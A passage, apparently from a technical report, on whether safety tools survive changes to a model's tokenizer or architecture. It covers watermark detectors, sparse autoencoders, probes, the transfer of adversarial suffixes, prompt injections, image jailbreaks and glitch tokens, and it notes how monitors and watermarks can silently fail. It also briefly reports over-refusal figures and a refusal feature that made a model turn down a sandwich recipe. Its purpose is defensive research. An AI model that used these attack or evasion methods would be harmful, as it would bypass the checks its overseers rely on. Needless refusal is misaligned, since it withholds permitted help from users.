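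The filter can use a different tokenizer from the main model, though. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also produce many short tokens, so Zychlinski and Kainan add a second check with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an old English model, to recognize them. A developer could likewise keep the retired tokenizer just for the filter, with its old threshold. The filter could then no longer reuse the tokens produced for the main model, but running a separate tokenizer takes very little compute.

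### Detecting watermarks in text

Text watermarks also often depend on the vocabulary. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer plants in a model's output so that software can later recognize the text as machine-written. In a common design, the previous token and a secret key determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly favors the green ones. The detector encodes a text with the same tokenizer, recreates the splits and counts the green tokens. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green each time and $g$ of the text's $T$ tokens are green, it computes

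$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

With half the vocabulary green, 140 green tokens out of 200 give $z = 40/\sqrt{50}$, or about 5.7, which is very unlikely by chance. If the detector uses a different tokenizer from the model that wrote the text, it recreates the wrong splits. About half the tokens will then look green, so $z$ will be close to zero and the text will seem to have no watermark.

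The detector therefore needs the new tokenizer to recognize the new model's output, and still needs the old one to recognize the old model's. The developer can't tell from a text alone which model wrote it, so they have to run both versions of the detector. If each version wrongly flags 1 percent of human writing, the two together can flag up to 2 percent, so the developer may want to make each test stricter.

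The detector receives only the text, so it also relies on the model writing canonical tokens. Models almost always do, but the OLMo-2 model that Wolf and colleagues trained with heavy random cutting mostly did not. A developer who trained a model that way would lose much of the watermark without changing the vocabulary.

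## Do interpretability tools still work on the changed model?

A guard model that reads text can keep working when the main model's vocabulary changes, but interpretability tools read activations, and changing any component alters those. This is a minor problem for a probe if the developer has kept the training texts, because refitting it takes little compute. Losing a full set of sparse autoencoders is a much bigger problem.

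### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list, ideally ones that a person can name. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announces a set of autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models and shows one feature that responds to text about online scams and fraudulent emails.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on the same release, give the equations. For an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers, the encoder computes the strengths of $M$ features, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

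$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The function $\sigma$ sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.4 becomes 0 and a value of 0.6 stays 0.6. In its basic form, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_0,$$

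where the first term is the reconstruction error and $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of active features. Training needs no labels. Researchers name the features afterwards, usually by having another language model describe the texts that activate each one most.

All these weights and thresholds fit the activations at one place in one network. Even within one model, activation vectors can differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers, so an autoencoder trained on layer 12 is no use at layer 20.

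Training a new autoencoder doesn't reproduce the old list of features either. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting values. Only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of the features in one had a close counterpart in another. If a developer's monitor tracks feature 4,012, that number will refer to a different feature after retraining, so someone has to find and name the relevant features again.

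### What each change breaks

Features that respond to one particular token are most at risk of no longer working after a tokenizer transplant. If the new tokenizer no longer has " lock" as a token, the vector that activated its feature may never occur. Features for broader ideas should work better, especially after the early layers, because models put split words back together in those layers. But this is only a tendency, since OLMo-2's refusal probe failed on many retokenized requests even in the final layer.

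Positions also stop lining up, so comparing the two models' activations at the twelfth token may mean comparing different pieces of text.

A new model may also have activation vectors of a different width. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, uses 2,880 numbers per position and Qwen3-8B uses 4,096, so multiplying one model's activations by the encoder matrix of an autoencoder trained on the other produces an error. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B have the same width, so an autoencoder trained on one will run on the other without an error, but the features it outputs will mean nothing.

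Replacing the token mixer can remove the activations that a tool takes as input. McDougall and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. If a developer converts an attention layer to a state-space scan, the attention-output autoencoder for that layer loses its input, while the residual-stream autoencoder still has one.

Researchers also trained transcoders, which imitate an MLP using sparse features and make it possible to trace how one feature affects another. When tracing, researchers usually hold the attention pattern fixed, which makes the direct links between features linear. A state-space layer has no attention pattern, so they would have to hold something else fixed, such as its input-dependent coefficients. This also makes the layer linear, but it would require new software.

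A design that moves a model's reasoning out of text and into vectors removes the tools that read written reasoning, however good they were.

Nobody seems to have published a test of an autoencoder trained before the change on a model with a transplanted tokenizer or a converted mixer. The published evidence covers milder changes to a single model and comparisons between separately trained models.

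### Reusing an autoencoder on a compressed model

Developers compress a model by pruning it, which sets some weights to zero, or by quantizing it, which stores the weights with fewer bits. The tokenizer, width and layers stay the same, so this is the easiest case for reusing an autoencoder trained on the original model.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half the attention and MLP weights of Gemma 2 2B using Wanda, which removes weights that are small or receive weak inputs. They then compared the original autoencoders for layer 12 with new ones trained on the pruned model. The table gives the share of the pruned model's activation variance that each explained.

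| Site | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.802 | 0.859 |
| MLP output | 0.631 | 0.750 |
| Residual stream | 0.867 | 0.883 |

The original autoencoder lost little in the residual stream and more at the MLP output. Even at the MLP output, it did better than the retrained autoencoder on a test of whether separate features hold separate facts, such as a city's country and its language. Gupte and colleagues also suggest pruning the autoencoder itself, but in the residual stream the pruned autoencoder explained no more variance than the unpruned one.

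Borobia and colleagues got an even better result with an official autoencoder for Gemma 3 1B. After they removed half the model's weights with Wanda, the unexplained share of the variance rose only from 0.011 to 0.024. They conclude that developers who prune this way can keep their autoencoders. But the same pruning raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 64 to 34,020. The autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activations well even though the model had practically stopped working as a language model, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features still mean what they did.

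A stricter test checks each feature separately. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) ran Gemma 2 2B on the same text before and after rounding its weights, and measured the correlation between each feature's activations in the two runs. A feature "survived" if its correlation was above 0.9 and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5.

| Bits per weight | Survived (%) | In between (%) | Damaged (%) | Change in perplexity (%) |
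|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | +2.6 |
| 7 | 81.3 | 18.7 | 0.0 | −5.6 |
| 6 | 51.3 | 48.7 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| 5 | 27.7 | 66.4 | 5.9 | +17.7 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 32.9 | 54.7 | +46.1 |

At 6 bits, nearly half the features had become blurred, though the model predicted text almost as well as before. The apparent improvement at 7 bits is somewhat doubtful, because the unmodified model's perplexity was 459 under one way of running the test and 46 under another. The results also depend on the chosen cutoff of 0.9. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, lowering the cutoff to 0.8 raised the share of features that survived at 6 bits from 62 to 80 percent.

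Duan's results also suggest why overall reconstruction can look good even when many features are lost. At 6 bits, 92 percent of the features in the quarter with the highest peak activations survived, compared with 5 percent in the lowest quarter. Weak features contribute little to the total variance, so losing them barely changes an average over all activations. A developer whose monitor depends on a weak feature should check whether that particular feature survives.

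Duan simulated the simplest rounding method and left open whether blurred features still work for steering or auditing. The results support keeping an old autoencoder after 8-bit quantization but not after 4-bit quantization with this method.

### Carrying features over with a linear map

When two models have different widths, a researcher can learn a map between their activations and translate the old tools. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same family, such as Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They ran both models on the same web text and trained two maps, one in each direction. With activations written as rows, $h_A$ for the smaller model and $h_B$ for the larger, these are

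$$h_A \mapsto h_A P_{\uparrow} + b_{\uparrow}, \qquad h_B \mapsto h_B P_{\downarrow} + b_{\downarrow}.$$

Training reduces the error of each map and also penalizes the pair if translating an activation there and back doesn't return the original.

To use the small model's autoencoder on the large model, one can translate an activation down, apply the autoencoder, and translate the result back up. Because the maps consist only of multiplication and addition, they can be folded into the autoencoder's own weights:

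$$W_e' = P_{\downarrow}W_e, \quad b_e' = b_{\downarrow}W_e + b_e, \quad W_d' = W_dP_{\uparrow}, \quad b_d' = b_dP_{\uparrow} + b_{\uparrow}.$$

The translated autoencoder has the right width for the larger model, but it works clearly worse than one trained on that model. For the Gemma pair, Chen and colleagues report an unexplained variance of 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that the translated features can span only as many dimensions as the smaller model has.

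The translated autoencoder works better as a starting point for further training. On the Pythia pair (70 and 160 million parameters), starting from it took 30 to 50 percent less compute to reach about 90 percent explained variance, including the compute used to learn the maps. For autoencoders with few features, learning the maps took more compute than it saved.

Simpler tools needed less repair. Across eight classification tasks, probes trained on the smaller Pythia model and applied to translated activations were, on average, about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Steering vectors were less reliable. Vectors that made one Gemma model answer in a particular language worked in the other model for some languages but had little effect for others, and vectors for following formatting instructions transferred worse.

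Features for the structure of text, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for its content tended to transfer either well or badly. A feature for weapons or fraud is about content, so a developer can't assume it transferred well just because the average feature did.

Every pair in this study shared a tokenizer, and Chen and colleagues trained the maps on general web text instead of chat templates. The maps may therefore be inaccurate at the template's markers, where refusal tools often read activations. Bosco and Srinivasan rotated a refusal direction from Llama into Falcon-Mamba, which has a different tokenizer, but they transferred a single direction rather than a dictionary of thousands.

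### Comparing models that use different tokenizers

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It learns one list of features, and a feature can have a direction in each model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained crosscoders on two pairs of models with different tokenizers. One pair was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The other was GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate a larger model.

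Training requires pairs of activations for the same piece of text, so they first had to line up the tokens:

1. They run both models on the same text and skip whitespace and special tokens.
2. They compare the text of the next token in each model. If it is the same, they keep the two activations as a pair.
3. If it differs, they add the next token on whichever side has less text, and repeat until the two sides match. For example, one tokenizer has "1989" as a token and the other splits it into "198" and "9".
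4. They keep the activation at the last token on each side, since by then the model has processed the whole stretch.

In a test on 1,000 texts, this procedure fully aligned 99.2 percent of them for the first pair and 99.1 percent for the second. Most of the failures were conversations, often with unusual characters such as curly quotation marks or emoji. The researchers collected 100 million activation pairs from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. Skipping special tokens leaves out the template markers, which is a drawback for safety work.

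An ordinary crosscoder favors features that both models share, because these reduce the error for both at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5 percent of the 131,072 features for each model and let the two share the rest. If $I_A$ and $I_B$ are the reserved sets and $I_S$ the shared one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum\left(\|X^A - F_{I_A \cup I_S}W_d^A\|^2 + \|X^B - F_{I_B \cup I_S}W_d^B\|^2\right) + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

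Here $X^A$ and $X^B$ are the two models' activations, $F$ contains the feature strengths, and $W_d$ contains the decoder weights. The last term revives features that have stopped activating.

Qwen's reserved set contained a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declined to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Both findings confirmed existing suspicions, but a third was new to the researchers. GPT-OSS had a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, though the model then mostly invented the requested text instead of reciting it.

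To check these features, they steered both models with the Qwen and Llama features on 30 prompts. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. They also asked the models about other countries, to rule out a general feature for propaganda or national pride. They then trained a separate linear map between the models and used it to translate each feature. A Claude model rated how similarly the original and the translation affected behavior, from 1 to 5, and every feature they highlighted got the lowest similarity rating. The low ratings support their claim that each feature is specific to one model, although a poor map would also produce low ratings.

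The method needs this much checking because most of the features in the reserved sets didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. The results also vary by chance between training runs. In three runs on Llama and Qwen, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature and some narrower features about China appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening, followed by other tests.

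A developer could train a crosscoder on a model before and after a tokenizer change and look for refusal features that appear only in the old version. This might be harder than the published use, which compared models from separate developers. In preliminary work, the researchers had trouble comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, and a model with a transplanted tokenizer would also share most of its weights with the original.

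The method takes a moderate amount of computing. Collecting the activations for one pair took three high-end GPUs about a day, and training a crosscoder took one GPU another day. Naming the features took around 500,000 queries to a language model. Even without a crosscoder, a developer could use the alignment procedure to run Duan's test of individual features after a transplant that leaves the model's width unchanged.

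### The cost of a full set of autoencoders

Google's move from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 shows how much compute and storage it can take to cover a new model family fully. McDougall and colleagues trained new autoencoders for every layer of five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, at three sites per layer. At some layers, they trained versions with up to a million features. They also trained transcoders for every layer and tools that span several layers, which take much more compute to train. According to Google DeepMind, the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total.

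Google DeepMind (2024) reported that making the previous set, for Gemma 2, took about 15 percent of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. Storage grew about fivefold for the new set, though much of the increase comes from covering more models with more kinds of tools.

To save work, McDougall and colleagues started the autoencoders for the Gemma 3 chat models from those for the corresponding pretrained models, then trained them further on the chat models' answers. But they started the single-layer autoencoders for the pretrained models from random values, not from the Gemma 2 autoencoders. Chen and colleagues' maps might have saved part of that training, but nobody has shown that such maps work between model generations with different tokenizers.

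Most developers don't need a full set of autoencoders to watch for a few known problems. Training one autoencoder at a well-chosen layer takes a tiny fraction of the compute, and training a probe takes even less.

### Refitting probes

The recipe for a production probe is short. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They developed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products. They pass labeled prompts through the model, save the activations $X_i$ from one middle layer, and train the probe $f$ to predict the labels $\ell_i$:

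$$f^* = \arg\min_f \sum_i \mathrm{BCE}\big(\sigma(f(X_i) + b),\, \ell_i\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) measures how far these probabilities are from the labels. The researchers then choose an alarm threshold using separate prompts, with a heavy penalty for false alarms on harmless requests. A developer can refit such a probe for a new model by passing the same prompts through that model and repeating these steps.

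Some settings may also need to change. One of the best probes in the study averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a new tokenizer would change how much text each window covers. Training probes on long prompts cost more than ten times as much for similar results, so Kramár and colleagues designed probes that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. A developer would have to check that these probes still work on long prompts in a new model, particularly one with a different token mixer.

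In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman (2026) compared ways to move probes between model families and concluded that retraining on the new model takes little compute and is usually preferable if the labeled texts are still available. If they aren't, for example because they came from private conversations that the developer had to delete, the developer can align the two models on unlabeled text. The simplest probes, which are based on the difference between two averages, as refusal directions are, transferred best. Flexible maps between the models fit the alignment text more closely than rotations did, but probes transferred with them worked less well.

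Other researchers try to make probes portable from the start. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its angle to the activations of a fixed set of reference prompts. With 315 reference prompts, each activation becomes a list of 315 numbers, whatever its original width. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead translates each model's activations into a shared space. One set of probes in that space had an average AUROC of 0.966 on four models, compared with 0.963 for probes fitted to each model separately. But the shared probes' training data came from those same four models, so the comparison doesn't show how well the probes work on a model added later.

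Probes often keep working after smaller updates. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to their distilled and instruction-tuned successors. The probes transferred even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that quantization mostly left probes intact, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes for refusal were comparatively stable.

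Duan repaired the unreliable probes without labels by aligning the updated model's activations with the old model's. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, according to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026). But the standard was lenient, since a repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. A monitor with an AUROC of only about 0.70 would miss many harmful requests or raise many false alarms.

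A probe may need a new threshold even if its AUROC is unchanged, because AUROC measures only whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. If an update raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but many more harmless prompts could cross the old threshold. Developers should therefore set the threshold again after changing any component, using prompts run through the new model.

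While refitting the probe, the developer can rely more on a classifier that reads text. In Kramár and colleagues' combined system, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8 percent of the total, to a language model that reads the prompt. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone. The developer could send the language model a larger share until the probe is refitted, though this would cost more to run.

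## Do earlier red-team findings still apply?

Red teams attack a model and record what gets past its safety training. After a developer changes a component, some of the recorded attacks will probably keep working and others will fail, depending on what they exploit. An attack can rely on the meaning of a request, an exact string of tokens, one model's internal vectors, or one image encoder. Nearly all the evidence comes from trying attacks on separately trained models, so it bears only indirectly on changing a single component.

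### Attacks on the input and attacks on internal vectors

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that an attack can transfer between models if it changes the input itself, such as the wording of a request. An attack that changes a model's internal vectors usually won't transfer. Their argument starts with two networks that give the same output for every input but use different internal coordinates. The first computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi$ turns the input into a vector and $w$ turns that vector into an output. The second uses

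$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{\mathsf T}w$$

for some invertible matrix $Q$, and the two changes cancel out.

If an attacker changes $x$, both outputs change by the same amount, because the networks agree on every input. If the attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal representation, the first output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$. Suppose $w$ and $\delta$ are both $(1, 0)$ and $Q$ rotates vectors by 90 degrees. The attack then changes the first output by 1 and does not change the second.

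When $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the share of the harm that carries over is typically about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ in size. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, that is about 1.2 percent, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

Real models differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture but different random seeds. Images altered to fool one classifier fooled the others almost as often, but alterations designed for one classifier's hidden-layer vectors mostly failed on the others. Old attacks on hidden-layer vectors may therefore fail on a newly pretrained model, even if its architecture hasn't changed.

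One attack on language models places a series of 80 learned vectors before a prompt to weaken refusal. Attacks learned on one model mostly had no effect on other models of the same width, though their strength also varied a lot between training runs. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model: the original and checkpoints from fine-tuning on three datasets. The activations of any two versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for separately developed models.

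Such attacks should therefore survive a change that mostly preserves a model's coordinates. A tokenizer transplant may be such a change, since the learned vectors bypass the tokenizer and enter the same layers as before. Attention linearization may be another if training keeps each new layer's output close to the original's. Nobody seems to have tested either case. This matters mainly for open models, because the attacker has to run the model's weights.

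### Attacks that rely on meaning

An attack that works through its meaning should survive a new tokenizer as long as the model still understands it and falls for it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best measurements of such attacks, which come from a public competition. The 464 participants planted instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code to try to make an AI agent take a harmful action without revealing it to the user. Of about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 succeeded.

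Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on every other model. The attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 25 to 64 percent of the time on the more vulnerable models, but only 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Attacks that beat a developer's most resistant model are therefore the most worth keeping.

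The 13 models came from nine developers and use several tokenizers, so a new tokenizer alone is unlikely to stop attacks of this kind. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), about an earlier competition, also found high transfer between models and warned that different AI systems could fail together. However, participants in the 2026 competition could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on others, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

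Some attacks rely partly on format. Text that imitates a model's own reasoning was the most successful strategy in the competition. In the reruns it worked 27 percent of the time, compared with around 30 percent for the best strategies. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this is because models expect such reasoning in different formats. But attacks with fake delimiters were among the three types that transferred best, so a developer can't count on a new chat template to stop attacks that imitate formatting.

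### Attacks that rely on an exact string

An adversarial suffix is a short piece of apparent nonsense that, added to the end of a harmful request, makes a model answer it. Attackers find suffixes by automated search on a particular model, but some also work on other models. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) took 100 harmful requests and generated 100 suffixes for each, giving 10,000 suffixes for each of four small models. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 results per model.

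The best predictor of success was how far a suffix moves the model's activation away from refusal. If $v$ is the refusal direction, $a$ the activation at the end of the request and $a'$ the activation with the suffix added, they define the push as

$$\Delta = a \cdot v - a' \cdot v.$$

If the request scores 6 along the refusal direction without the suffix and 2 with it, the push is 4. With no other factors considered, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 in Llama 3.2 1B and by 35 in Llama 2 7B. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5 percent of the variation in every model.

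Favoring suffixes with a larger push raised their success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. This supports a causal link between push and success, though the effect was small.

Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder model to attack, transferred to Qwen2.5 3B more often than Qwen's suffixes transferred to Llama. For transfers from Llama to Qwen, a larger push again predicted success. Too few attacks transferred from Qwen to Llama for the analysis to find any reliable predictor.

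These results suggest that many old suffixes will stop working after a tokenizer change. The new tokenizer will often split the nonsense text into different pieces, so the model will receive vectors that the search didn't cover. But models with different tokenizers can be vulnerable to the same text, so some suffixes may still work.

### A defense against transferred attacks

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, present a defense against attacks found on other models. It trains a model to represent harmful requests differently from a second, frozen model, called the anchor. To compare models of different widths, they use centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each model they make a table $K$ of how similar its activations are for every pair of prompts, center it, and compute

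$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K_1, K_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K_1, K_1)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K_2, K_2)}}.$$

HSIC measures how closely two tables match. CKA is 1 if the same prompts are similar in both models and 0 if the models' similarity patterns are unrelated. Training lowers CKA for harmful prompts, while other loss terms move those prompts toward refusal and keep harmless answers close to the original. The training uses 30 harmful prompts and no attack examples.

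On five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, at most 1.1 percent of transferred suffix attacks succeeded after training. The largest drop was on Mistral 7B, from 36 percent to about 1 percent. Wertheizer and colleagues credit mainly the repulsion from the anchor, but their own test on Mistral doesn't support this:

| Weight on repulsion | Transferred attacks that succeeded (%) | Change in over-refusal (points) |
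|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | +32.4 |
| 0.18 | 0.0 | +76.4 |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 1.1 | +4.1 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | +49.0 |

The attacks failed even without repulsion, so the other training terms were enough to stop them. Repulsion kept over-refusal low, but only at the chosen weight. The right weight differs between models, so after changing a component, a developer would have to retune and retrain the defense. One training run takes 15 to 30 minutes on a single GPU.

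Attacks that work through meaning were harder to stop. One that repeatedly rewords the request still succeeded 42 percent of the time on the defended Llama 3 model, down from 50 percent. Attacks on the embedding vectors of the two largest models succeeded 40 to 88 percent of the time.

In the same paper, more similar pairs of models within a family shared far more suffix attacks (a rank correlation of 0.91). Across families the relationship reversed (−0.34), so similarity can't be the whole explanation. A model before and after a component change is more like two models from the same family, so CKA might give its developer a rough idea of how many old suffixes will still work.

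### Adversarial images

An image jailbreak is a picture whose pixels an attacker has altered to make a model comply with harmful requests. Two studies from 2024 found that these pictures didn't transfer between vision-language models, even when made using eight models at once. This was surprising because altered pictures do transfer between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks transfer between language models.

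Gupta and colleagues trace the failure to the projector. They gave several vision-language models the same 100 pictures and compared the resulting vectors. Just after the projector, no two models had similar vectors, but by the last layer, models built on the same language model did have similar ones. An altered picture therefore acts on the language model much like a change to its internal vectors. When they bypassed the encoder and optimized the projector's output vectors directly, the attack did transfer.

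They also tested text suffixes, without pictures, on 16 vision-language models. They optimized each suffix on two models and tried it on the other 14, with success rates from 0 to 100 percent. Suffixes seemed to transfer better between models with the same language model, while sharing an image encoder made little or no difference. All 16 models had image encoders attached late, so the results may not apply to models trained on pictures from the start.

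If a developer replaces the encoder and retrains the projector, old image jailbreaks will probably fail, but text jailbreaks will probably keep working. The language model would still be vulnerable to the vectors that the old images produced, and an attacker might find new images that produce similar vectors.

Newer attacks also transfer better. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier attack images were fitted too closely to one model, and report strong transfer with a method that avoids this. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) presents highly transferable attacks on frontier models. Images that contain readable instructions rely on what the text means, so they should work with any encoder that can read them, even a hardened one.

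### What it means when an old attack fails

If an old adversarial suffix or retokenization stops working after a tokenizer change, the new tokenizer may simply have split the attack into different tokens. The model may be just as easy to push away from refusal, and a new search might quickly find another attack.

To learn whether the weakness is gone, a red team has to repeat the search on the new model with the same effort and compare the success rates. It can do this only if it recorded the search method and the number of attempts, not just the successful strings.

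Attacks can also fail by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed. For the Claude and GPT models, the success rate on these reruns was 50 percent or somewhat higher. An attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row, even if the model hasn't changed. A red team should therefore rerun old attacks several times on both the old model and the new one.

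The way a team collected its attacks can also make a new model look more resistant than it is. In the competition reruns, 45 percent of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the attacks were chosen because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none were chosen that way for Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition. Gemini 3 Pro may well be more resistant, but part of the gap comes from this selection.

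### Rarely trained tokens

A new vocabulary can also introduce weaknesses that no old attack would reveal. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes how this happens. Developers usually build the tokenizer from a smaller collection of text than they use to train the model. If a username appears often in the first collection but hardly ever in the second, it gets its own token, which the model barely learns to use. Byte pair encoding may also merge two pieces into a long fragment and then merge that into a whole word, after which the fragment keeps its token but rarely appears alone.

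Land and Bartolo find such under-trained tokens in two steps. First, they look for unusual embeddings. In models with separate input and output matrices, the input embedding of an unused token tends to stay small or shrink toward zero. In models that use one matrix for both, they compare each token with a set $R$ of tokens known to be unused. With $e_j$ for the embedding of token $j$, they compute

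$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} e_i, \qquad d_j = 1 - \frac{e_j \cdot u}{\|e_j\|\,\|u\|}.$$

A small distance $d_j$ is suspicious because training pushes the embeddings of all unused tokens in much the same direction. The second step is to prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens. A token is confirmed as under-trained if the model always gives it a probability below 1 percent. In an early OLMo model, this method found 175 of the 191 under-trained tokens confirmed by testing the whole vocabulary.

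Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of a vocabulary. Reusing a tokenizer with different training text produced more of them. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer was trained on the same text as the model, had 10. OLMo reused that tokenizer with other data and had about 175.

Tokenizer design also affects how many tokens are under-trained. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers of similar size in a model with 1 billion parameters. Both were built from the same text and shared the first 90 percent of their vocabulary. The tokenizer that filled the rest with multi-word entries had far fewer under-trained tokens than the one that kept adding pieces of words.

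After a tokenizer transplant, a constructed embedding can have a normal length and direction even if the model has never been trained on that token. The embedding check may therefore miss problem tokens, so testing the model's behavior is safer.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten models and counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters.

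| Model | Vocabulary size | Glitch tokens | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 29,451 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 36,045 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 48,287 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 15,878 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 22,026 | 17.2 |

These shares are much higher than Land and Bartolo's because the test is stricter. Many models misspell or miscount tokens that they otherwise handle well, so the higher shares don't show that the problem has grown. The count depends on the model as well as the vocabulary, since the two Llama models have the same tokenizer but different counts.

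An ordinary user can run into a glitch token by accident. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, described a game of building forts. When the question had a space between "fort" and "awesome", the model described the library.

Glitch tokens can also weaken refusal. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 percent. They replaced each glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text, choosing the replacement that worked best in tests. This retokenization cut the unsafe rate to 6.1 percent without changing the models' weights.

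Across the ten models, the method repaired 85 percent of glitch tokens on average. The list of replacements fits only one tokenizer and one version of a model, so the developer has to rebuild it after changing either. Rebuilding took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight GPUs. Deleting the glitch tokens from the tokenizer's merge rules is simpler but does more damage. In Qwen3.8-27B, removing "rastructure" also split "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then failed the test on that word.

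A search for under-trained tokens won't find every troublesome vocabulary entry. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found groups of ethically concerning tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B that seem to have been too common in the training text.

Outsiders can sometimes look for under-trained tokens in a closed model by examining an open model with a similar vocabulary. For example, OpenAI's *gpt oss* page says the company's open models use an extended version of the tokenizer from GPT-4o and o4-mini. Candidates still need testing on the closed model, because its training text may have differed.

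Strange output alone doesn't prove that a token is under-trained. Tang and colleagues cite Claude Opus 5 as a recent model with glitch tokens, but their source, the forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, is about an unfinished phrase made of common words. Its author suspects that the model treats the phrase as an incomplete prompt and fills in the rest.

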